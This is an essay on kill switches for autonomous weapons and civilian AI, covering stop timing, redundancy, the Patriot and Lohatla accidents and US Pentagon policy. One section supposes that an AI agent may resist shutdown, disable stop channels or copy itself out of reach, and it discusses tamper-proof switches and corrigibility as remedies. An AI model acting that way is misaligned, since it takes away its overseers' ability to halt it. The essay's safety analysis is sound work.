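# Off switches for autonomous weapons and for civilian AI systems

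## What a reliable off switch has to do

An off switch, or kill switch, is anything that lets an authorised person halt a machine, whatever the machine is doing. Industry has many of them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) cites the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions.

Armed forces also want off switches on their autonomous weapons. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more human input, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons, requires controls with clear procedures for activating and deactivating their functions. It also commits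 the department to having the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

An army can insist on a known way to halt a machine that picks its own targets, but it is less clear that civilian AI can have one. Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Part of the reason is that stopping any system requires many things to go right, most of them beyond the button itself.

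### The steps of a stop

Suppose a driverless tractor is ploughing a field beside a road while a supervisor watches on a screen in the farm office. A navigation fault sends the tractor towards the road. Someone has to notice the fault, decide that it warrants a stop and send the command. The tractor has to receive the command, carry it out and end up in a safe state. Then the supervisor has to confirm that it has stopped. Any one of these seven steps can fail even when the other six work.

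An operator can miss a fault because a sensor has broken or the screen shows an old position. The fault can also look like ordinary work, since a tractor heading for the road looks much like one about to turn at the end of a row. The Pentagon directive addresses this problem by calling for "transparent feedback on system status". Software faults are often harder to notice, because a program deleting the wrong files issues the same commands as one tidying up.

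The decision to stop a system can fail for human reasons. The supervisor may not have the authority to stop the tractor, or may wait to be sure because a needless stop loses an hour's ploughing. Part of Nitzberg's worry about AI is that people would have to judge whether to pull the lever, perhaps before they have all the information. Feldgoise and colleagues list what somebody would need to know before ordering an AI system to stop, including where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive action to end it is, who controls that action, and how to reach them. An organisation can settle some of this in advance, at least the contact details, and every question left open until the emergency slows the decision.

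The next two steps are about communication. The control panel may be dead, or the supervisor may send the command to the wrong tractor. A hill may block the radio signal, or someone may jam it. The receiver may also reject a genuine command because its check on the sender's identity has malfunctioned.

Even when the command arrives, the brakes may stick, or the computer that should act on it may be the one whose crash caused the trouble. That is a good reason to give the stop its own hardware. A stopped machine also isn't always safe. A tractor that halts in the middle of the road is still a hazard, and for an aircraft in flight, cutting the power would be the worst choice.

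Confirming that the machine has stopped is the easiest step to forget. A light on the panel may show only that the command went out, so the supervisor needs evidence from something other than the transmitter, such as a camera or a second position sensor.

### The time available

A stop that works but comes too late is no use. Process engineers have a name for the deadline. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, takes it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. The condition for a useful stop is then

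time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to act < time before serious harm

where "act" covers everything from the arrival of the command to the safe state.

Suppose the tractor is moving at 3 metres per second and is 60 metres from the road when the fault begins, so it would reach the road in 20 seconds. The supervisor needs 6 seconds to notice and 5 to decide, the command takes 1 second to send, and the tractor needs 2 seconds to brake. The tractor therefore stops after 14 seconds, with 6 to spare. If confirmation takes 2 seconds and a backup channel needs 3 more, there is time for a second attempt, with 1 second left.

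Small changes can eliminate this margin. At 5 metres per second, the tractor reaches the road in 12 seconds, before the same supervisor can stop it. A supervisor watching several tractors might take 13 seconds to notice instead of 6, raising the total to 21. Better brakes would hardly help in either case, because the supervisor spends 11 of the original 14 seconds noticing and deciding.

The obvious remedy is to stop the tractor without waiting for a human to react. The farmer draws a virtual fence 10 metres short of the road, and a separate device cuts the drive whenever the tractor crosses it. The tractor covers those 10 metres in 3.3 seconds. If the device reacts in half a second and the brakes still take 2 seconds, the tractor stops in 2.5 seconds, before it reaches the road.

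Many engineers would still reject this fence. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note on automatic safety functions in process plants, gives the usual rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of the process safety time. Dearden measures both times from when the safety function triggers, since nobody may know when the underlying fault began. Measured this way, the tractor uses about three quarters of the time available, and the farmer would have to move the fence more than 15 metres from the road to satisfy the rule.

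The slack is there because equipment gets slower. Valves foul and stick, and sensors take longer to respond. Dearden calculates that the 50% rule allows response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded, which roughly doubles it over ten years. Dearden thinks the rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the kind of equipment and its length of service. The alternative in the note is to estimate the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final actuator at the end of their service, add them, and check the total against the deadline minus an allowance for imprecision in the trigger setting.

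For software, the deadline can be very short, and it may pass before anyone knows there is a problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an AI system that writes code for a company. Detecting misconduct and shutting the system down both take time, and meanwhile its code can enter the company's shared codebase and reach a product. The proposed answer is to require a review before anything the system writes can take effect anywhere important, which delays the harm instead of speeding up the shutdown. If staff find a problem later, they trace and remove everything the system has contributed since the last clean point, and hold it until someone has checked it again. This seems right where the operators control a step that the harm must pass through. It helps less with a payment or a message to a stranger, unless someone holds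 those for review too.

### Failed stops and false stops

The further the virtual fence is from the road, the more often it will halt a tractor that was only turning round. A stop mechanism can fail in two ways. In a failed stop, the machine does not halt when someone orders it to. In a false stop, the machine halts without an order from an authorised person, because of a fault or a command forged by an attacker.

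*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains the conflict with two safety valves in a row on a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow alone, so an emergency stop fails only if both valves fail, which is much rarer than one failing. But either valve can also close by mistake, so adding the second valve doubles the rate of false stops. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* points out that requiring two channels to agree before anything halts makes false stops rare but doubles the chance of a failed one.

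An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose each channel fails one time in a hundred when needed, triggers by mistake once in ten years, and takes a day to repair. Suppose also that the channels fail independently. The false-stop figures use Ye's formulas.

| Arrangement | Chance of a failed stop | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | once in 10 years |
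| Two channels, either can stop the machine | 1 in 10,000 | once in 5 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | about once in 18,000 years |
| Three channels, any two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about once in 6,000 years |

Adding a third channel and a majority vote makes both false stops and failures to stop rarer than with a single channel, though it requires extra equipment. The very low failure rates may be too optimistic, however, because they assume that failures are independent. A single event, such as a flood or a bad software update, can disable several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If only 5% of failures are of this kind, the three-channel system stops falsely about once in 200 years instead of once in 6,000, and the two-valve arrangement fails about once in 1,700 emergencies instead of once in 10,000.

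False stops are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, according to Ye. Operators lose trust in a mechanism that keeps halting the plant unnecessarily, and they bypass it, sometimes permanently. Every restart is also another chance for human error. An adversary makes the problem worse, because anyone who can forge the stop command can shut the system down.

Nitzberg's suggestion for AI, as Hall reports it, involves this trade-off. Each chip in a data centre would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop operating without one. A broken connection therefore could not prevent a shutdown, but it would halt the chips even if nothing else was wrong.

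### Three conditions, and what is different about AI

A reliable stop depends on three conditions. There must be a command path, meaning a way to order the halt that an authorised person controls. The command must be able to reach the machine, and the machine must not act against it. For the tractor, engineers can address the first two conditions with familiar means such as radios, backup channels and regular tests. The third hardly comes up, because a mechanical fault such as a stuck brake does not get worse in response to an attempt to stop the tractor.

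Civilian AI already complicates the first two requirements. An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on data. The model does nothing until a computer runs it, but many computers can run copies at once, and stopping one copy leaves the others running. Most people use the leading models as a service on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

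Stopping an AI system can be very simple when a company controls the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall about local cut-offs, but he called a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". In cases between these extremes, the switch may belong to someone other than the developer. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish levels at which a system can be stopped, from the chip and the data centre to the network and the software, each with its own owner. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, it can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or block one network address or many. A broad stop is more likely to reach every copy of the system, but it also cuts off more people who were doing nothing wrong.

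All of that is difficult but ordinary engineering and administration. The third condition becomes uncertain with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Developers typically make an agent by connecting a model to software tools and feeding the result of each action back to the model, which then chooses the next. Switching off an agent that is pursuing a goal usually leaves the goal unmet, so an agent capable enough to work that out may have a reason to prevent the shutdown. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis by an international group of researchers, warns that a sufficiently capable agent "may resist or circumvent shutdown to preserve its goals".

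A weapon can be autonomous in the military sense, selecting and engaging targets without further orders, and still have no representation of its own off switch and no plan that involves it. If designers put a goal-directed agent in charge of a weapon, the third condition would apply to that weapon too.

Extra channels also add much less safety than the table suggests if they are within reach of an agent that works against the stop. The table's figures are correct only if the channels fail independently, and an agent that has disabled one channel may go on to disable the next. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* therefore advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. The other approach is to build agents that accept being stopped, which researchers call corrigibility. The two approaches complement each other, because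 a switch beyond the agent's control still works only on machines it can reach, and an agent able to copy itself to another computer could put itself out of reach.

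## Why armed forces want to be able to stop their autonomous weapons

### Responsibility and the law

Commanders answer for what happens under their command, whether a soldier or a machine fired. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, two Rangers were wounded, and Ramos immediately accepted responsibility for the decision. An officer who may have to accept responsibility for a machine's actions has good reason to want some control over it after launch.

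In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the think tank CNAS, former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work argues that a commander can take responsibility for a weapon without being able to stop it. He agrees that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but he thinks a commander can accept it at launch for the whole range of things the weapon might do. Artillery officers already do this with shells, which nobody can call back. The argument depends on how well the commander can predict what the weapon will do, and a shell is much easier to predict than a machine that chooses its own targets.

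Armed forces also need to be able to stop their weapons to comply with the law of war. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the rule customary law, under which every state must do what is feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

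Whether an operator can feasibly stop an autonomous weapon depends on how long it takes to find and strike its target. Work describes an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Letting a human veto each strike would require 40 operators. He warns that requiring an off switch on every autonomous weapon could lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which might do more harm to civilians.

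This argument is convincing for a weapon that strikes in seconds, but less so for one that searches for a long time, because a civilian vehicle can enter the area after launch. The Pentagon faced this problem with LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and created new vulnerabilities.

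### The Patriot shootdowns

A weapon that goes wrong may kill people on its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, says Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more air traffic that it could mistake for a missile.

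The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

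This stop failed at the first step because the crew did not notice the fault. They believed a missile was coming at them, so they saw no reason to intervene. The inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. An American investigation found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

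Commanders then added what amounted to an off switch by putting the launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On the night of 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile at the predicted position, and its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a volunteer-compiled page, puts the loss at 00:45 local time.

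The standby arrangement worked until the director lifted it without realising what would happen. The feedback failed, because the director either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so there was still a chance to stop the engagement. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley calls that recommendation hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had shot at an aircraft.

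The official summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two launches. The two accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire, but in both, the people who could have stopped the engagement thought the target was a missile.

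### The limits of supervision

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, blamed the Tornado and F/A-18 losses partly on the division of work between Patriot's crews and its computers. The operating protocol was largely automatic, the crews had learned to trust the software, and the displays were poorly suited to the conditions. The task force thought the design would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

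When real threats are rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong in a large share of its alarms, and a crew that trusts every alarm will act on the false ones too. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But it had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so friendly aircraft made up two of its eleven targets.

The crews also had a job that people do badly. After the shootdowns, the general in charge at the Army's air defence centre described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says that people cannot stay alert for long when nothing unusual is happening, and that operators who have been watching a system instead of controlling it are slower to detect problems and act on them.

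Experiments support him. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without one. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong. Psychologists call this overreliance on automated aids automation bias.

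Taking over also uses up time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control from an automated car. With no emergency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically a second and a half longer if they had been reading. The exact numbers may not apply to air defence crews. But a 26-second takeover would use almost half of the minute that the Tornado's attackers had, before they began to think about the target.

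More training would presumably help, but Hawley says that the Army cut both training and the experience level of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, because Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles had made the Army complacent. It did so despite a paper he wrote in 1992 warning about automatic operation. Since 2003 the Army has taught operators to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

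### The gun at Lohatla

Sometimes even an alert and well-trained crew could not stop a weapon in time. On 12 October 2007, a South African battery was practising with eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns at the Lohatla training centre. The defence minister told parliament that the guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and were firing at targets on the ground (Lekota, 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*). The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others continued firing. When it resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

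The official account of the accident describes a mechanical failure, although the first press reports made it sound like a robot out of control. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a computerised gun spraying hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. According to the official account, the crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which a clamp should hold the barrel on its target. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a board of inquiry found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, as well as sheared pins in 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police both cleared the software. The gun was therefore not acting as an autonomous weapon and had not selected a target. The accident is still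 relevant because an autonomous gun that swung the wrong way would leave its crew just as little time to stop it.

Sources disagree on how long the burst lasted. The government's published text of the minister's statement to parliament gives under a second, but the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes the same statement as giving an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht reports that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. An eighth of a second cannot be right, because each barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute and would need roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20 shells.

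Two seconds is still too short for anyone to notice the fault, decide and send a command, so only a safeguard already in place could have helped. Richard Young, who ran a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops appeared to be missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said they would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. This is one outsider's interpretation, and the board blamed the mechanical failure. If Young is right, though, the gun lacked the equivalent of the tractor's virtual fence.

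### Weapons that nobody trusts

An army can lose the use of a weapon because of accidents like these. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, argues that a weapon can succeed only if its users are confident that it is effective and controllable.

By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But after Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. South Africa likewise withdrew its Oerlikon guns from use while the inquiry continued.

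An off switch alone is not enough to create this trust. Patriot crews could already abort a missile in flight, but the Air Force still insisted on approving each shot in advance because it had just seen that operators might not know when to abort.

### The flash war argument

A mistaken shot at an adversary may also provoke return fire. Some researchers fear that if both sides use automated systems, the result could be a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped drive down the US stock market within minutes.

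*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes how autonomous weapons could start a war that neither government wanted. Suppose one side's system misreads a movement and fires. The other side's system treats this as an attack and responds, and the first system responds in turn. Each step makes sense as a way of winning the engagement, but together they lead to war. The officers who could interrupt the sequence may have only minutes, and under that pressure they will probably defer to the machines' advice.

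The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, writes in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that nobody can predict how opposing sides' combat algorithms will interact, because each side must hide its own from the other. His example is two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other in 2011. Within a week, one bookseller was asking more than $23 million for a book that usually sold for about $50.

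The argument is weak in that a program like the one in the example can raise a price indefinitely, whereas weapons take time to arrive and eventually run out. Existing autonomous weapons also have narrow limits. CNAS explains that American ones attack only specific classes of target, and that those that search do so within a set area and time. Some, such as missile defence batteries, cannot invade another country. In Sharkey's scenario for 2040, thousands of robot tanks cross a border by themselves after one of them accidentally shoots down an airliner. Governments could avoid that by never giving tanks such freedom. The scenario in which hurried officers follow automated advice seems more plausible, because it does not require such tanks.

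Another objection is that people also cause disasters of this kind. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work blames overloaded human commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented the shootdown. Sharkey cites an opposite case from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received computer warnings of incoming American nuclear missiles, decided not to trust them, and reported a false alarm. Petrov had time to hesitate, which officers would not have in a flash war.

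Even if the danger is real, an off switch on one side's weapons only partly addresses it. A commander who halts them while the enemy's are still firing may lose the battle. The switch would be most useful just after the first mistaken shot, before the other side fires back. For later stages of the fighting, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would require automatic "circuit breakers" on all sides. If a measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants or fronts, rose too fast, these would pause or scale back attacks but leave surveillance running.

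The proposal concedes that an aggressor might stay below the threshold and that defenders might suffer short-term defeats. It also acknowledges that no central authority can halt a battle the way a stock exchange can halt all trading. Each side would therefore have to trust that the other had not disabled its circuit breaker, which would be hard to check without inspecting secret software.

### The military case against constant control

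Some officers think that the demand for human control is dangerous. Heins argues that an enemy can use a control link to track the weapon, jam the link so that no command arrives, or hijack it to send its own commands. Jamming is very likely in a war against a capable opponent, so a weapon that depends on its link could become useless when its owner most needs it. In Scientific American, Sharkey also warns that jamming would prevent operators from aborting an attack. He concludes that the weapons should be banned, whereas Heins wants to build weapons that can work without the link.

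Heins's other concern is speed. If an adversary lets its machines kill without waiting for approval, a side that waits may lose the engagement. Large numbers of drones add to this pressure. In January 2018, thirteen drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia stopped the attack, but three drones exploded when they hit the ground. Heins calculates that at the same rate, 300 drones would explode in an attack by 1,300. Russia's defences would probably have done worse against a raid that large, since it could overwhelm them.

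The argument about speed is strongest in defence. Even a critic such as Hawley supports automatic operation against large missile raids, because operators who tried to approve every shot would not keep up. The argument is more speculative for attacks. Heins admitted in 2018 that much of the technology was still in development, and recommended supporting an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

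Heins opposes requiring continuous human oversight but also allows for an off switch, suggesting that future weapons could carry a receive-only antenna for an abort code. The antenna would transmit nothing that an enemy could track, but jamming could still block the code.

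## What military rules require, and their exceptions

American policy is close to Heins's position. It allows weapons to choose and attack targets without a person's approval, and it requires several ways of stopping them. But it does not require operators to be able to stop every weapon after launch.

### What the Pentagon's directive asks for

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

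The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. Many people, including senior officers, have nevertheless taken it to mean that a human must approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones and believed in 2021 that the policy required "a human within the decision cycle". A four-star general made a similar mistake two months later. The colonel's mistake could have had practical effects, because he thought the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it expressly exempts from its strictest review.

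The directive requires controls to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating "system functions". For a missile battery, that could mean turning off the automatic mode, which would not stop a missile already in the air. Only the class of autonomous weapons that the Department of Defense calls "operator-supervised" must by definition let operators end an attack that has begun. Operators of these weapons must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition of an autonomous weapon includes this class but "is not limited to" it, so a weapon without any override can also qualify as autonomous.

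Another rule requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers for two hours. When the two hours are up, or if the drone drifts into the next valley, it must stop or get new instructions. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only stop.

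This works like the tractor's virtual fence. It needs no radio link, but it does need a correct position, which an enemy can falsify by imitating satellite navigation signals. It also would not stop a drone from attacking a school bus in the permitted valley during the first hour. The directive does not specify what terminating an engagement means for an aircraft in flight, which might return, crash or blow itself up.

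The 2023 version added the limit on area; the Department of Defense's 2012 text mentioned only time. Other wording became weaker. In 2012, testing and training were supposed to "ensure" that weapons kept within their limits, but now they must provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. This definition reflects the conflict between failed stops and false stops, since a weapon that stopped at the slightest doubt would be safe but could not carry out its mission.

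The directive also requires safeguards against tampering, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. These safeguards should also protect the off switch from forged commands.

### The "governable" principle

In February 2020, the secretary of defence adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governable principle includes a commitment to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The 2023 directive applies all five principles to AI in weapons.

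This is the closest American policy comes to requiring an off switch. It covers a weapon that misbehaves within its limits, which the rule on time and area does not, and it explicitly concerns systems already in use, unlike the rule on controls. But it sets no deadline for deactivation and does not require a working link to the weapon.

The principle also applies only to AI, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. CSIS gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library, and dives on a match. Conventional software is enough for that. According to CSIS, when the American military calls a system AI-enabled, it almost always means that the system uses machine learning. An American weapon like Harpy could therefore count as autonomous and still fall outside the principle.

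### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

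At the first review, reviewers check that the design will end attacks that exceed the commander's limits. At the second, they check that the procedures for deactivating the weapon are clear, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires new reviews.

Many systems do not need these reviews, and some are outside the directive altogether.

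| System | Senior review | Must operators be able to end an attack under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Mines, unguided shells and bombs, munitions steered by hand, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles | No, outside the directive | No rule in the directive |
| Semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles fired at a chosen target | No | Not by definition |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles | No | Yes |
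| Supervised autonomous weapons defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | No | Yes |
| Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers | No | Not by definition |
| Other autonomous weapons | Yes, unless waived | Only if operator-supervised |

The "governable" principle adds its own requirement to any weapon in the lower five rows that uses AI.

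The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new and could be very broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it would cover a robot dog that carried supplies and had a cannon to defend itself. If the dog came across enemy tanks, it could fire at them even though the weapon had never had a senior review. The exemption covers only attacks on objects, but Breaking Defense points out that tanks usually have people inside.

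The 2023 version also extended the exemption for defending bases to "networked defense", in which the weapon and the base can be in different places. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that a weapon may still fire when the network is down and no supervisor can see what it is doing. The directive's definitions suggest a stricter reading. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. On that reading, a weapon that its operators could not contact would not qualify for the exemption.

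The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not to select new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits this requirement. The omission may make little difference, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets whenever the link fails would count as autonomous and would need a review unless an exemption covered it.

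In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews. The rules on deactivation, time and area are in a different part of the directive and still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check that the weapon satisfies them. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The current waiver clause omits that exception, although another clause still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews.

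### Weapons that nobody can recall

Armies already use many weapons that no operator can stop after firing, including shells, unguided bombs and some guided weapons. The Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks on to a target the gunner has chosen and then flies there without further contact. The directive classifies such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the intended target.

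The anti-armour bomb that Work describes is similar because nobody can call back its 40 small munitions. Mines can remain active for years and have their own treaty rules.

For most of these weapons, the last real chance to stop an attack is before firing. This is tolerable for a missile that flies for a few seconds towards a tank the gunner can see, but harder to accept for a weapon like Harpy, which can circle for nine hours, because the situation on the ground may change completely in that time.

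### Attempts to put the rules into law

The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The draft would put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to let operators supervise them and to include methods for intervention or termination, as well as fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Weapons would also have to give their controllers enough monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

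The draft's rule on stopping weapons goes further than the directive, which by definition requires an override only for supervised weapons. The draft is less strict in other ways. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording repeats the directive's vaguest phrase. The Arms Control Association describes only one categorical ban on autonomy in weapons, which covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons.

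Most of these provisions come from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted as a basis. The text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI. But a memo on the bill, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), calls for a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold".

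That condition seems mistaken. Reliability makes some stops unnecessary, but even a weapon that identifies every tank correctly may need to be stopped when orders change, for instance because the crew has surrendered or a ceasefire has begun.

The bill would also allow weapons that no human continuously monitors, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The secretary of defence would have to find such a weapon safer than verified alternatives and notify the defence committees in Congress, which would have 30 days to object.

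The House Armed Services Committee instead wanted the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that produces lists of targets for humans to attack is not a weapon, so the directive's current rules do not cover it by itself.

A separate House bill from July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for every intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The "or" means oversight alone would be enough. The bill would exempt missile defence, where automatic fire is most justified but where the Patriot system also killed three allied airmen.

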